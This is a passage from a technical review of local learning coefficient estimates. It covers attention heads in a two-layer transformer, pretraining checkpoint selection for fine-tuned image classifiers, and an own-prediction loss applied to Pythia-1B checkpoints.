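Two heads in the second layer are induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the same text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, an induction head helps to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads in the first layer, which attend to the token just before the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by the research group Redwood Research that tested this account in other two-layer models. Forcing a previous-token head to attend exactly to the previous token preserved 99% of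 its contribution to the loss. A simple matching rule preserved about 65% of an induction head's contribution.

This model has two previous-token heads and one head that attends mainly to the current token. Wang and colleagues call the other eleven multigram heads. These store common sequences of tokens, with or without gaps, such as "Chamber of Commerce" or "prevent ... from". Some specialize in matching brackets and quotation marks.

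On the pretraining data, heads with the same function had similarly shaped LLC curves over training. In the second layer, the multigram heads that stored more distinct sequences tended to have higher estimates at the end of training. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower estimates.

### The two induction heads on code

Before estimating LLCs on code, Wang and colleagues predicted that a head storing sequences common in prose but rare in code would have a lower LLC on code than on the pretraining data. They expected an induction head to have a higher LLC on code, because code constantly repeats variable names and syntax. The estimates agreed with both predictions.

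At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), had nearly identical estimates on the pretraining data, but head 1:6 had a significantly higher estimate on code. Jesse Hoogland, who co-wrote the paper, described this to Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* as a sign that one of the two heads matters more for code.

Ablation supports this reading. The predictions that worsened most without head 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without head 1:7. The timing also fits. On code, the estimate for head 1:7 peaked several thousand training steps before the estimate for head 1:6. Wang and colleagues compared these peaks with a score for in-context learning, the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, which falls as a model learns to use earlier text. With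 head 1:7 ablated, the score dropped when the code estimate for head 1:6 peaked. With head 1:6 ablated, it dropped when the code estimate for head 1:7 peaked.

The choice of data revealed a difference between two components that looked alike on the full mixture. For a fine-tuned model, the same method could show that a head matters more for the new task than its estimate on web text suggests. To tell whether fine-tuning caused the difference, one would also have to measure the base model on the same data, because head 1:6 specialized in code without any fine-tuning.

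When all the weights were free to vary, changing the data usually had a simpler effect. Wang and colleagues tried children's stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts and several human languages. The curves mostly looked like the original shifted up or down, and only programming languages changed the shape much. Some turning points moved by up to about a thousand steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to using an $n\beta$ of 30 instead of the 23 used in earlier work on the same model, which is a reason to keep $n\beta$ fixed when comparing datasets.

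### Clustering, second derivatives and other training runs

Wang and colleagues checked the grouping of heads by function with four clustering algorithms, so it doesn't depend on judging the curves by eye. They ran the algorithms on each head's curve on the pretraining data joined to its curve on code. In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. They separated the first layer less clearly, putting one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads when they made two groups. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by inspection because standard measures of cluster quality worked poorly with only eight curves per layer.

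They also compared the estimates with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, which they estimated from 100 data samples and 50 random vectors. On the pretraining data, the trace partly separated the types of head, but the curve for head 1:6 looked much like those of the multigram heads. They called the result on code inconclusive because the trace was very noisy, so it doesn't independently support the finding about code.

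Wang and colleagues trained three more models from different random starting points. Clusters fitted to the first run mostly carried over to these models, although they mislabeled one previous-token head and missed one current-token head. Two of the four runs developed only one induction head, so they had no pair that could separate on code. The general grouping of heads is therefore better supported than the result about heads 1:6 and 1:7.

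Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, found the same division using susceptibilities, which measure how an average over nearby weights responds to a slight change in the data distribution. All the sampling uses the pretraining loss, so the trained weights don't need to minimize the loss on code. In all four runs, one pattern in the susceptibilities separated the induction heads and the first-layer heads that feed them from all the other heads. This pattern explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. A component on which the heads responded almost alike explained most of the rest.

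### Evaluation data from a one-layer model

In a second use of restricted data, Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much each head contributes to predicting simple multigrams. No ready-made dataset contains only those patterns, so they trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn simple multigrams but can't combine heads from different layers. They then used its predictions as the standard for the two-layer model:

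$$L_M(w) = \text{average over contexts } S \text{ of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(S)\,\|\,f_w(S)\big).$$

Here $M(S)$ and $f_w(S)$ are the probabilities that the one-layer and two-layer models assign to the next token after the text $S$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when these probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The one-layer model only supplies target probabilities for the next token in existing texts. Using tokens sampled from it as targets on the same contexts would add a constant to the loss and leave the LLC unchanged, but with more noise.

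Early in training, the estimates on this loss resembled those on the pretraining data. The two sets began to diverge in the stage from about 6,500 to 8,500 steps. From then on, the estimates fell for the multigram heads in the first layer but kept rising for those in the second layer, where they fell later and less steeply. Wang and colleagues concluded that the first-layer heads were giving up simple multigrams to support second-layer heads with more complex patterns, such as nested brackets.

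They found examples of such a move by ablation. At 8,500 steps, a first-layer head was responsible for predicting "ago" in phrases like "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head had taken over. Further ablations indicated that the second-layer head for brackets had come to depend on first-layer multigram heads for nested brackets.

The falling estimates have another possible cause. As the two-layer model learns patterns that the one-layer model can't represent, its predictions move away from those of $M$. Its weights then probably stop being a minimum of $L_M$, since small changes to them could bring its predictions closer to those of $M$. In the two-parameter model, such a displacement lowered the estimate even when the curvature stayed the same. A falling curve could therefore mean that a head has lost simple multigrams, or only that the model as a whole now predicts better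 than its reference. The evidence for the first explanation comes from the ablations.

For a fine-tuned model, the analogous evaluation data would be text generated by its base model, or existing text with the base model's predictions as targets. The estimate would then measure how tightly the base model's behavior constrains the fine-tuned weights. This also wouldn't require the original pretraining data, which developers often don't release.

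But it would not guarantee a minimum. The base weights minimize the loss on the base model's own predictions, but the fine-tuned weights may not. In the two-parameter model, the base model and the model fine-tuned with replay both output 1 on the pretraining input (1, 1), so the fine-tuned weights are at a minimum on that input. On the fine-tuning input (1, 0), the base model outputs 0.5 and the fine-tuned model outputs 2. The loss there is $(a-0.5)^2$, whose gradient at $a=2$ is 3 rather than 0. Prompts from the fine-tuning set will usually cause this problem, because fine-tuning is meant to change the answers to them. Text resembling the pretraining data is a better choice if fine-tuning has left the model's predictions on it almost unchanged.

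### Why an estimate can rise on part of the data

Wang and colleagues interpret a head's LLC on the pretraining data as the information it holds about all the patterns in that data. Its LLC on code would then be the information about only the patterns that occur in code, so it could not exceed the LLC on the pretraining data. In the exact theory, too, a mixture's LLC at a shared minimum is at least as high as that of any of its parts, even when only one head may vary. But the estimate for an induction head was higher on code than on the pretraining data, as Wang and colleagues had predicted from the frequency of induction patterns.

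As in the two-parameter model, the frequency of a pattern affects the estimate but not the exact LLC. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, a direction contributes half its full value when its curvature is about 6.7. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 on the tokens it helps to predict and zero on all others. The table shows the result for two such directions, using a perfect sampler and frequencies invented for illustration.

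| Pattern that constrains the direction | Share of tokens, mixed text | Share of tokens, code | Estimate, mixed text | Estimate, code | Exact LLC on either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 2% | 10% | 0.115 | 0.300 | 0.5 |
| Sequence common in prose | 2% | 0.2% | 0.115 | 0.015 | 0.5 |

The estimate for the first direction nearly triples on code, and the estimate for the second almost vanishes, while both exact LLCs stay the same. This reproduces what Wang and colleagues observed for induction heads and multigram heads. It also suggests another interpretation of the result, that the estimate measures how strongly a dataset constrains a head at the chosen settings. This depends on both what the head has learned and how often it is needed on that dataset.

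Curvature can raise an estimate on part of the data only up to a limit. If code makes up a share $p$ of the mixture and the weights minimize the loss on both code and the rest, the curvature on code is at most $1/p$ times the curvature on the mixture. For a loss that is quadratic over the sampled region, multiplying the curvature by $1/p$ has the same effect as multiplying $n\beta$ by $1/p$. The estimate on code at $n\beta=30$ therefore can't exceed the estimate on the mixture at $n\beta=30/p$, or $n\beta=600$ if code makes up 5% of the mixture. Running the sampler on the mixture at that higher $n\beta$ would test the curvature explanation. An estimate on code above the limit would mean one of the assumptions is false or the sampler is inaccurate.

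The other explanation to consider is that the trained weights don't minimize the loss on code, because a slope on code can cancel an opposite slope on the rest of the mixture. The rule about mixtures would then not apply. This is quite possible, but a slope by itself can't explain the rise. If the loss on code is quadratic, a gradient $g$ along the head's weights lowers the estimate by up to

$$\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma} = 4.5\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

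at these settings. A gradient of length 1 could lower it by 4.5 and one of length 0.1 by at most 0.045. So a slope is a greater threat to the other half of the result, the fall in the multigram heads' estimates on code. Part of that fall could come from a slope, and so could part of the gap between the two induction heads. Measuring the gradient of the code loss for each head would show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

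Wang and colleagues took their code from a separate GitHub dataset, not from the filtered training data. If that code contains patterns entirely absent from the training data, it isn't strictly part of the mixture, and even its exact LLC could be higher than the mixture's.

The sampler may also be inaccurate where the curvature is high. With the published step size of 0.001, SGLD remains stable on a quadratic loss only if the curvature is below about 127, and it overestimates well below that limit. At a curvature of 50, a direction would contribute 0.77 instead of the correct 0.44, even without minibatch noise. Wang and colleagues report that the largest curvature of the whole model reached about 5,000 during training. That direction may lie mostly outside the attention heads, but if some of a head's own directions have curvature above 50, concentrating the data on its patterns would further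 inflate the head's estimate.

Higher curvature on code, perhaps exaggerated by the step size, is therefore the most likely reason for the rise. Repeating the estimates with smaller steps and a range of values for $n\beta$ would test this. With a perfect sampler at a shared minimum, the estimate on the mixture should eventually reach the estimate on code as $n\beta$ increases.

### Whether the order of the estimates is reliable

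Wang and colleagues say they have "reason to believe" that if one head in a transformer has a higher LLC estimate than another, its true LLC is also higher. They don't claim that the estimates themselves are accurate, because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. They note that Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, obtained accurate estimates in some cases where the true value is known.

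This is plausible for heads with similar curvatures, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose one head has 10 quadratic directions of curvature 100 and another has 20 of curvature 1, with all other directions free in both. Their exact LLCs are 5 and 10, but at the settings Wang and colleagues used, a perfect sampler would return 4.7 and 1.3, which reverses the order. The same can happen when one head is measured on two datasets. If the weights are at a shared minimum and the code is part of the mixture, the exact LLC on code can't be higher than on the mixture, so the measured rise on code is an example.

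Some evidence suggests that ranking heads by estimated LLC is useful even where the ranking doesn't match that of the exact LLCs. Wang and colleagues also ablated each head by replacing its output with its output on a different text. The ranking of heads by the resulting damage was very close to their ranking by LLC estimate at the end of training. This supports using the estimates to measure how much a head matters on the chosen data. But ablation generally takes less compute, so someone who needs only the final ranking may not need an LLC.

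The curves over training gave more distinctive information. Wang and colleagues say they could not have clustered the heads confidently, or seen the connection between induction and code so clearly, from the final estimates alone. A typical comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version has only two checkpoints, so to apply this method one would want to save intermediate ones, estimate every head on the same datasets with the same settings, and check at each checkpoint how far the weights are from a minimum of each loss.

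## Image classifiers measured before fine-tuning, on old and new classes

The first published LLC experiments to involve fine-tuning are in Munn and Wei (2025), *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*. They ask which of several pretrained checkpoints (saved sets of weights) will perform best after fine-tuning on a new task. They assign each checkpoint two LLCs, one for the pretraining loss and one for the downstream loss, their name for the loss on the new task. Both LLCs describe the checkpoint before fine-tuning. Munn and Wei measure only the accuracy of the fine-tuned models, so the experiments can't show how fine-tuning changes an LLC. The work first appeared in 2024 as *Leveraging Free Energy in Pretraining Model Selection for Improved Fine-tuning*.

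### Two free energies for one checkpoint

Munn and Wei split an image classifier into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, the final linear layer that turns those features into a score for each class. They define a ball $B$ around a checkpoint $w^*$, varying only the backbone weights and keeping the head at its pretrained values. In Wang and colleagues' terms, both LLCs are therefore weight-refined as well as data-refined.

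The loss $K$ is the average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to the model's predictions. It differs from the usual cross-entropy loss by a constant and is zero only when the predictions match the true probabilities. For $m$ downstream examples, the downstream free energy is

$$F_{\text{down}} = -\log\int_B e^{-mK_{\text{down}}(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; mK_{\text{down}}(\tilde w)+\lambda_{\text{down}}\log m ,$$

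where $\varphi$ is the prior and $\tilde w$ is the point in the ball with the lowest downstream loss. The free energy is low when many backbones close to the checkpoint already do well on the new task. The pretraining free energy uses the $n$ pretraining examples, their empirical loss $\hat K_{\text{pre}}$ and an inverse temperature $\beta$:

$$F_{\text{pre}} = -\log\int_B e^{-n\beta \hat K_{\text{pre}}(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; n\beta K_{\text{pre}}(w^*)+\lambda_{\text{pre}}\log n .$$

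The second approximation holds on average over pretraining datasets and assumes that the checkpoint minimizes the pretraining loss within the ball.

A low downstream free energy should predict good fine-tuning, but Munn and Wei can show this only for Bayesian predictions, which average over many nearby weights. Their expected test error is about $K_{\text{down}}(\tilde w)+\lambda_{\text{down}}/m$, where $m$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. Dividing the free energy by $m$ gives the same loss term but a complexity term $\log m$ times larger, so the result is an upper bound on the error and may rank checkpoints differently. The error formula also holds only for large $m$. With an LLC of 100 and 25 examples, its complexity term would be 4, but guessing evenly among five classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only 1.6.

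### Moving to the best nearby point

A pretrained checkpoint usually doesn't minimize the downstream loss, so it has no LLC for that loss. Munn and Wei instead define the downstream LLC at $\tilde w$, a point where the loss is lowest within a closed ball. Such a point always exists if the loss is continuous. Their notation, $\lambda^1(w^*)$, still refers to the checkpoint $w^*$, although the LLC describes the loss around $\tilde w$.

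The remedy works well if the ball contains a local minimum of the downstream loss. If the loss is still falling at the edge of the ball, however, $\tilde w$ lies on that edge and the exponent partly reflects the shape of the ball. The two-parameter model shows how large the effect can be. Its pretrained weights are (0.5, 0.5) and its downstream loss is $(a-2)^2$. (It has no separate head, so both weights vary.)

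| Radius of the ball | Lowest downstream loss in it | Where | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | (1.5, 0.5), on the edge | 3/2 |
| 2 | 0 | the line $a=2$, through the interior | 1/2 |

For the smaller ball, the weights within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss form a thin cap at the edge of the disc. The cap's height is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and its width to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so its area shrinks like $\varepsilon^{3/2}$. The downstream loss doesn't depend on $b$, but $b$ still contributes 1/2 to the exponent because moving away from the lowest point along the curved edge raises the loss.

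If the loss slopes down to the edge of a ball with $d$ free weights, the exponent there is typically $(d+1)/2$. For a backbone with 11 million weights this is about 5.5 million, however degenerate the network is. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* gives a smaller example of how the exponent depends on the region. The function $xy^2$ has an exponent of 2/3 at the origin when $0\le x\le y$, but 1/2 when $0\le y\le x$.

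Anyone using this remedy should therefore report the radius and check that the gradient at $\tilde w$ is close to zero. A sampler with a Gaussian prior has no boundary, but if the prior stays centered at the checkpoint, the sampler still starts on a slope and can return negative values like those found earlier in the two-parameter model.

Freezing the head causes another difficulty when the classes are new, because a head trained on 64 classes has no output for a sixty-fifth. Munn and Wei assume for convenience that the heads for both tasks are the same size, but one would still have to choose which old output stands for each new class. The downstream loss, and possibly its LLC, would depend on that choice.

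### Proposition 5.1

Pretraining usually happens before anyone knows the downstream task, so Munn and Wei want to control the downstream free energy using pretraining data alone. Their Proposition 5.1 involves two measures of how the data change. $M$ is the largest ratio between the probability of an example, image and label together, in the downstream data and its probability in the pretraining data. $D$ measures how much the labels change for a given image. It is the average KL divergence from the downstream label probabilities to the pretraining ones, taken over downstream images. If $M$ is finite and $\lambda_{\text{down}}\le\lambda_{\text{pre}}$, the proposition states that

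$$K_{\text{down}}(\tilde w)+\lambda_{\text{down}}\frac{\log m}{m} \;\le\; M K_{\text{pre}}(w^*)+D+\lambda_{\text{pre}}\frac{\log m}{m} .$$

The left side is the downstream free energy per example, to leading order. The proof has little to do with the LLCs because it assumes their order. It bounds the downstream loss at the checkpoint by $MK_{\text{pre}}(w^*)+D$, then uses the fact that the best point in the ball can't have a higher loss than the checkpoint.

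Munn and Wei illustrate $M$ with Gaussian inputs whose labels follow the same rule in both datasets. For one-dimensional inputs with means $\mu_0$ (pretraining) and $\mu_1$ (downstream) and standard deviations $\sigma_0>\sigma_1$,

$$M=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\exp\left\{\frac{(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2}{2(\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2)}\right\}.$$

If the downstream inputs have the same mean and half the spread, $M$ is 2. If they have a larger spread, $M$ is infinite, because the ratio grows without limit in the tails. In many dimensions, $M$ can be very large even for similar distributions. A 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values. If these values were independent Gaussians with a spread 1% smaller in the downstream data than in the pretraining data, $M$ would be about $2.6\times10^{13}$.

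Munn and Wei also give an example in which $M$ is infinite. If one dataset contains only horses and the other only cars, the downstream data contain images that never occur in pretraining. The right side of the inequality is then infinite, so the proposition gives no useful bound. The assumption of a bounded ratio comes from earlier Bayesian theory. Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues used it in 2007 in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different*.

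The bound on the loss also needs a condition that the proposition leaves out. A counterexample has a single input with two possible labels, each with probability 0.5 in pretraining but with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 downstream. The model has one weight and gives the first label a probability of $0.4-w^2$. Both losses are lowest at $w=0$, and both LLCs are 1/2. With $M=1.8$, $D=0.368$ and a pretraining loss of 0.020, the bound gives a downstream loss of at most 0.405, but the loss is 0.551.

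The proof replaces a ratio of probabilities with its maximum, $M$, inside an average of logarithms. This is valid only if the terms the ratio multiplies aren't negative, but they can be negative for individual labels. The step is valid if each input has the same label probabilities in both datasets, because the average over labels is then a KL divergence, which can't be negative. It is also valid if the pretraining loss at the checkpoint is zero.

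### When the downstream LLC cannot be higher

The assumption about the LLCs holds if each input has the same label probabilities in the pretraining and downstream data, $M$ is finite, and the checkpoint has zero pretraining loss. Then $K_{\text{down}}\le MK_{\text{pre}}$ everywhere in the ball, and both losses are zero at the checkpoint. By the volume argument used earlier for mixtures, the downstream LLC can't be higher than the pretraining LLC. But the checkpoint is then already a minimum of both losses, so there is no need to move to another point in the ball.

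The two LLCs can differ even when only the distribution of inputs changes, although Munn and Wei say that they are equal in that case. In the two-parameter model, suppose that pretraining had used both kinds of example in equal numbers and the downstream data contain only the second kind. At the shared minimum (2, −1), the labels are unchanged, $M$ is 2 and the loss is zero, but the LLC falls from 1 to 1/2. The LLCs would be equal if each loss were at most a constant multiple of the other, as with mixtures of both kinds in different proportions, but here the bound holds in only one direction.

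When the loss is not zero, the downstream LLC can be higher than the pretraining LLC. In the one-weight model with the conflicting losses $w^2$ and $(w-1)^2$, pretraining on a 30/70 mix of the two kinds of example ends at $w=0.7$ with an LLC of 1/2. If the downstream data contain only the second kind, the labels are again unchanged and $M$ is about 1.43. In a ball of radius 0.1 around $w=0.7$, the best point is $w=0.8$, at the edge. The loss rises linearly from there, so the exponent is 1, twice the pretraining LLC. A ball of radius 0.5 contains the minimum at $w=1$, so the exponent is 1/2.

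Real classifiers rarely have zero loss on fresh data, and new tasks often change the labels, so $\lambda_{\text{down}}\le\lambda_{\text{pre}}$ is an assumption that needs testing for these classifiers.

### Choosing between checkpoints

Given the bound, Munn and Wei recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest value of $mMK_{\text{pre}}(w^*)+\lambda_{\text{pre}}\log m$. As with the ordinary free energy, a lower LLC can outweigh a higher loss when the dataset is small, but $M$ also matters. Suppose one checkpoint's loss is 0.01 higher than another's and its LLC is 10 lower. With $M=2$, it has the lower value for downstream datasets of up to about 4,200 examples, but with $M=100$ only up to about 35. The choice depends more on the pretraining loss as the two datasets become less alike.

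This choice is based on an upper bound, so a checkpoint with a smaller upper bound than another may still have a higher downstream free energy, particularly when $M$ is large and the bound is loose.

To apply the rule, Munn and Wei estimate the pretraining free energy with the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). This is $n$ times the average pretraining loss over weights that SGLD draws near the checkpoint at $\beta=1/\log n$. The same draws give an LLC estimate $\hat\lambda$, and the two are related by

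$$\text{WBIC}=n\hat L_{\text{pre}}(w^*)+\hat\lambda\log n ,$$

where $\hat L_{\text{pre}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the pretraining examples. The WBIC therefore adds the loss at the checkpoint to the complexity, whereas the LLC estimate removes that loss.

### ResNet-18 on CIFAR-FS

The main experiments use CIFAR-FS, which splits the CIFAR-100 images by class. Munn and Wei pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 64 classes and fine-tuned it on 20 others, with 600 images per class in both sets. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, using six learning rates, six batch sizes and five values of momentum (how much of the previous update each step carries over). With five random seeds for each value, this gave 85 checkpoints at the end of pretraining.

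Pretraining used plain stochastic gradient descent without a weight penalty, and the WBIC was computed on the same randomly cropped and flipped images. The sampler therefore used the same loss that pretraining had reduced, so these checkpoints are reasonable candidates for measuring a pretraining LLC.

Munn and Wei fine-tuned each checkpoint in two ways, both times replacing the head with a randomly initialized one:

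- **Full fine-tuning:** 100 steps on 80% of the images from all 20 new classes, with accuracy measured on the other 20%.
- **5-shot fine-tuning:** 100 steps on five images from each of five new classes, with accuracy averaged over 100 such tasks.

They compared the WBIC with two other measures that need only pretraining data. Geometric complexity measures how sharply a network's output changes as its input changes. Neural collapse describes how tightly the features of each class cluster. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each measure with accuracy after fine-tuning, where −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a decreasing straight line.

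| Measure at the checkpoint | Full fine-tuning | 5-shot fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining free energy (WBIC) | −0.820 | −0.890 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.767 | −0.443 |
| Neural collapse | −0.632 | −0.188 |

Free energy has the strongest correlation in both columns. Its lead over geometric complexity is clear for 5-shot fine-tuning but small for full fine-tuning. The 85 checkpoints come from only 17 training settings. If each setting counts as one independent observation, the correlation of −0.820 has a rough 95% interval of −0.93 to −0.56.

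Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered the WBIC and raised the accuracy. Munn and Wei found the same pattern with a different network and dataset when they pretrained and fine-tuned VGG-16 on mini-ImageNet.

### What the correlations leave untested

The experiments don't test Proposition 5.1, because the 20 new classes never appear in pretraining. As with the horses and cars, this makes $M$ infinite and the bound vacuous. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why free energy predicted accuracy well here.

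The theory and the experiments also differ in which weights change. In the theory, the backbone varies while the head stays fixed. The experiments trained both, with a learning rate of 0.01 for the new head and 0.0001 (full fine-tuning) or 0.001 (5-shot) for the backbone. Accuracy after 100 steps probably depends largely on how easily a new head can use the pretrained features. Low free energy might go with features that are easy to use, but the definition of downstream free energy doesn't include learning a new head.

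The WBIC is the sum of a loss term and an LLC term, so its correlation with accuracy could come from either or both. The pretraining set has 38,400 images, so a difference of 0.01 in loss changes the WBIC as much as a difference of 36 in the LLC estimate. Munn and Wei argue that the relative weight of the two terms doesn't matter among checkpoints with equal pretraining loss, but 17 different training settings may not end at the same loss. The table of correlations doesn't include either term separately. Reporting them would take almost no extra computation, since the same draws yield both.

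The theory also implies a different weighting of loss and LLC for small tasks. With 25 downstream examples and $M=1$, one unit of LLC offsets a loss difference of 0.13 under the theory, but only 0.0003 in the WBIC. The WBIC may still be a good predictor, but for 5-shot tasks it matches the theoretical quantity only if $M$ is around 470.

The sampler may also have missed some of the complexity. Munn and Wei used $\gamma=1$, a step size of $2\times10^{-7}$ and 3,000 steps, with $n\beta$ at about 3,600. A perfect sampler would assign almost the full 1/2 to a quadratic direction with a curvature of 0.1. With these settings, a chain started at the checkpoint hardly has time to spread out along that direction, so its average would be only about 0.05. The average would be 0.30 at a curvature of 1 and 0.48 at 10. These figures assume exact gradients and no burn-in period. All checkpoints had the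 same settings on CIFAR-FS, so the comparison between them may still be informative, but it gives more weight to sharply curved directions.

Training choices could also affect free energy and accuracy separately. In the batch-size sweep, every run had 50,000 steps, so each run went through the data about 21 times with batches of 16 and about 670 times with batches of 512. Models trained with larger batches might transfer worse because they made many more passes through the old classes. Comparing checkpoints with the same training settings, or matching the number of passes through the data, would be a stricter test.

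Munn and Wei estimate the LLC only on pretraining images, never on downstream data, which is their most important omission for choosing evaluation data. Their correlations support using a summary of the pretraining loss landscape to predict transfer, but they don't show whether an LLC computed on the new data would predict transfer better, or whether it is usually lower than the pretraining LLC.

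### Related work since 2024

No published follow-up seems to estimate the downstream LLC, but later work on choosing checkpoints strengthens the case for looking at the downstream data. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a study of models pretrained on electrical recordings of the brain, concludes that choosing a checkpoint requires downstream evaluation. Between epochs 29 and 49, one model's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its accuracy after full fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model got worse on 16 of 23 tasks as its pretraining loss continued to fall.

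*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found pretraining loss similarly unreliable for models of molecules. It also tested the trace of the Hessian, which Munn and Wei cite as a predictor of transfer in language models. The trace gives one value per checkpoint, so it can't explain why a checkpoint improves on one task and gets worse on another. The pretraining free energy has the same limitation, which a downstream LLC could in principle avoid.

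A few examples of the new data may be enough for some purposes. *Neural Coherence* (2025) selects checkpoints using statistics of a network's activations on a small number of unlabeled target examples. An LLC on the downstream loss would need labels and more computation, so it would be worth using to select checkpoints only if it predicted transfer better than such methods.

The missing estimate is feasible on CIFAR-FS. One could fit a new head to each checkpoint with the backbone fixed, then freeze the head and train the backbone on the new classes within a chosen radius. If the gradient at the resulting point is close to zero on fresh images, SGLD over the backbone weights would give a downstream LLC there. Repeating this with the head free would show how much freezing the head affects the estimate. Training the backbone this way is itself a form of fine-tuning, so the estimate would describe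 the resulting weights and would not be a property of the pretrained checkpoint alone.

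## A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B measured against the model's own predictions

All the estimates so far depend on whether the trained weights minimize the chosen loss. Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun avoid this condition in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* by replacing the labels in the data with the trained model's own predictions. They apply the resulting loss to all 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Pythia-1B is only pretrained, so the study can't show how fine-tuning affects an LLC. But the same loss would work for a fine-tuned model, and the study's tests of SGLD are relevant to estimating LLCs for other models of this size.

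### How the own-prediction loss works

The own-prediction loss needs a set of inputs but no labels. One runs the trained model on the inputs and records the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. Then one changes the weights by some amount $u$, runs the changed model on the same inputs, and averages the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

$$K(u) = \text{average over inputs } x \text{ of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{u}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

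When $u=0$, the two models are identical and the loss is zero. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the trained weights are an exact global minimum. This holds for any inputs and at any point in training, including at random initialization.

Suppose the next token in a string is a closing bracket, and the trained model assigns probability 0.6 to a closing bracket and 0.4 to an opening one. The usual cross-entropy loss on the correct token is 0.51. If a change in the weights raises the closing bracket's probability to 0.7, this loss falls to 0.36, and if a change lowers it to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69, so the trained weights are not at a minimum of this loss. The own-prediction loss rises from 0 to about 0.02 in both cases.

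The two losses are closely related. If the correct tokens follow a distribution $q$, the rise in cross-entropy is

$$K(u) + \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sum_y \big(q(y\mid x)-p_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)\big)\log\frac{p_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)}{p_u(y\mid x)} .$$

All of the slope at the trained weights comes from the second term. That term is zero if the model's probabilities equal those of the data, and both losses then give the same LLC. The curvature of $K$ at the trained weights is the Fisher information, the matrix that measures how fast the predictions change as the weights change.

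*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) notes that the LLC is defined only at local minima but applies the estimator to checkpoints throughout training. With the own-prediction loss, each of those checkpoints would have a well-defined LLC, but it would be the LLC of a different loss.

### What the loss would measure in a fine-tuned model

For a fine-tuned model, the own-prediction LLC measures how tightly a set of inputs constrains the weights if the model is to keep its current behavior, whether that behavior is right, wrong or partly forgotten. One could compute it on web text even if fine-tuning had left a steep slope in the pretraining loss.

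Own-prediction losses also make the results on mixtures easier to use. Those results required the pretraining and fine-tuning losses to share a minimum, which they may not do in real models. With own-prediction losses, the trained weights always minimize the loss on any two sets of inputs. The exact LLC is therefore the same for every mixture of the two sets with positive proportions, and it is at least as high as the LLC on either set alone.

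However, an LLC measured against the model's own predictions doesn't show whether the model has learned the new task or forgotten the old one. In the two-parameter model, we can replace the KL divergence with the squared difference from the model's current output. The loss then depends only on how far $a+b$ (pretraining input) or $a$ (fine-tuning input) has moved from its current value, so the LLC is 1/2 on either input and 1 on a mixture, as at the shared minimum. These values are the same for the base model, the model fine-tuned with replay, and the model fine-tuned without replay, even though the last gets the pretraining answer badly wrong.

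The LLC is this insensitive here because the outputs are linear in the weights. In a neural network, fine-tuning can change the LLC, but we still couldn't tell from the change whether the model had improved. We could tell from the ordinary loss on the same data, so it makes sense to report both.

The own-prediction LLC is the complexity penalty for a Bayesian learner whose training labels come from the model itself, whereas the LLC of the fine-tuning loss concerns learning from the actual fine-tuning labels. With the model's own labels, Watanabe's variance condition holds automatically because the trained weights reproduce the label distribution exactly.

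### Earlier versions of the loss

Before the Pythia study, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) had proposed the same idea in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They defined a "behavioral loss" as the squared difference between the outputs of the original and changed models, and suggested that KL divergence may suit language models better. They wanted an LLC that would work for networks that had not finished training and would not count two different functions as equivalent merely because they have the same average loss.

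Bushnaq and colleagues also state that the LLC of the behavioral loss is at least as high as that of the training loss, because reproducing a model's outputs is a stricter requirement than reproducing its loss. This is not always true. Suppose a model with one weight outputs $w^2$ and the correct output is −1. The training loss $(w^2+1)^2$ has its minimum at $w=0$ and rises as about $2w^2$ nearby, so its LLC is 1/2. The behavioral loss, which compares the model's outputs with its output at $w=0$, is $w^4$ and has an LLC of 1/4. The argument considers which weights have zero loss, but an LLC also depends on how fast the loss rises around them.

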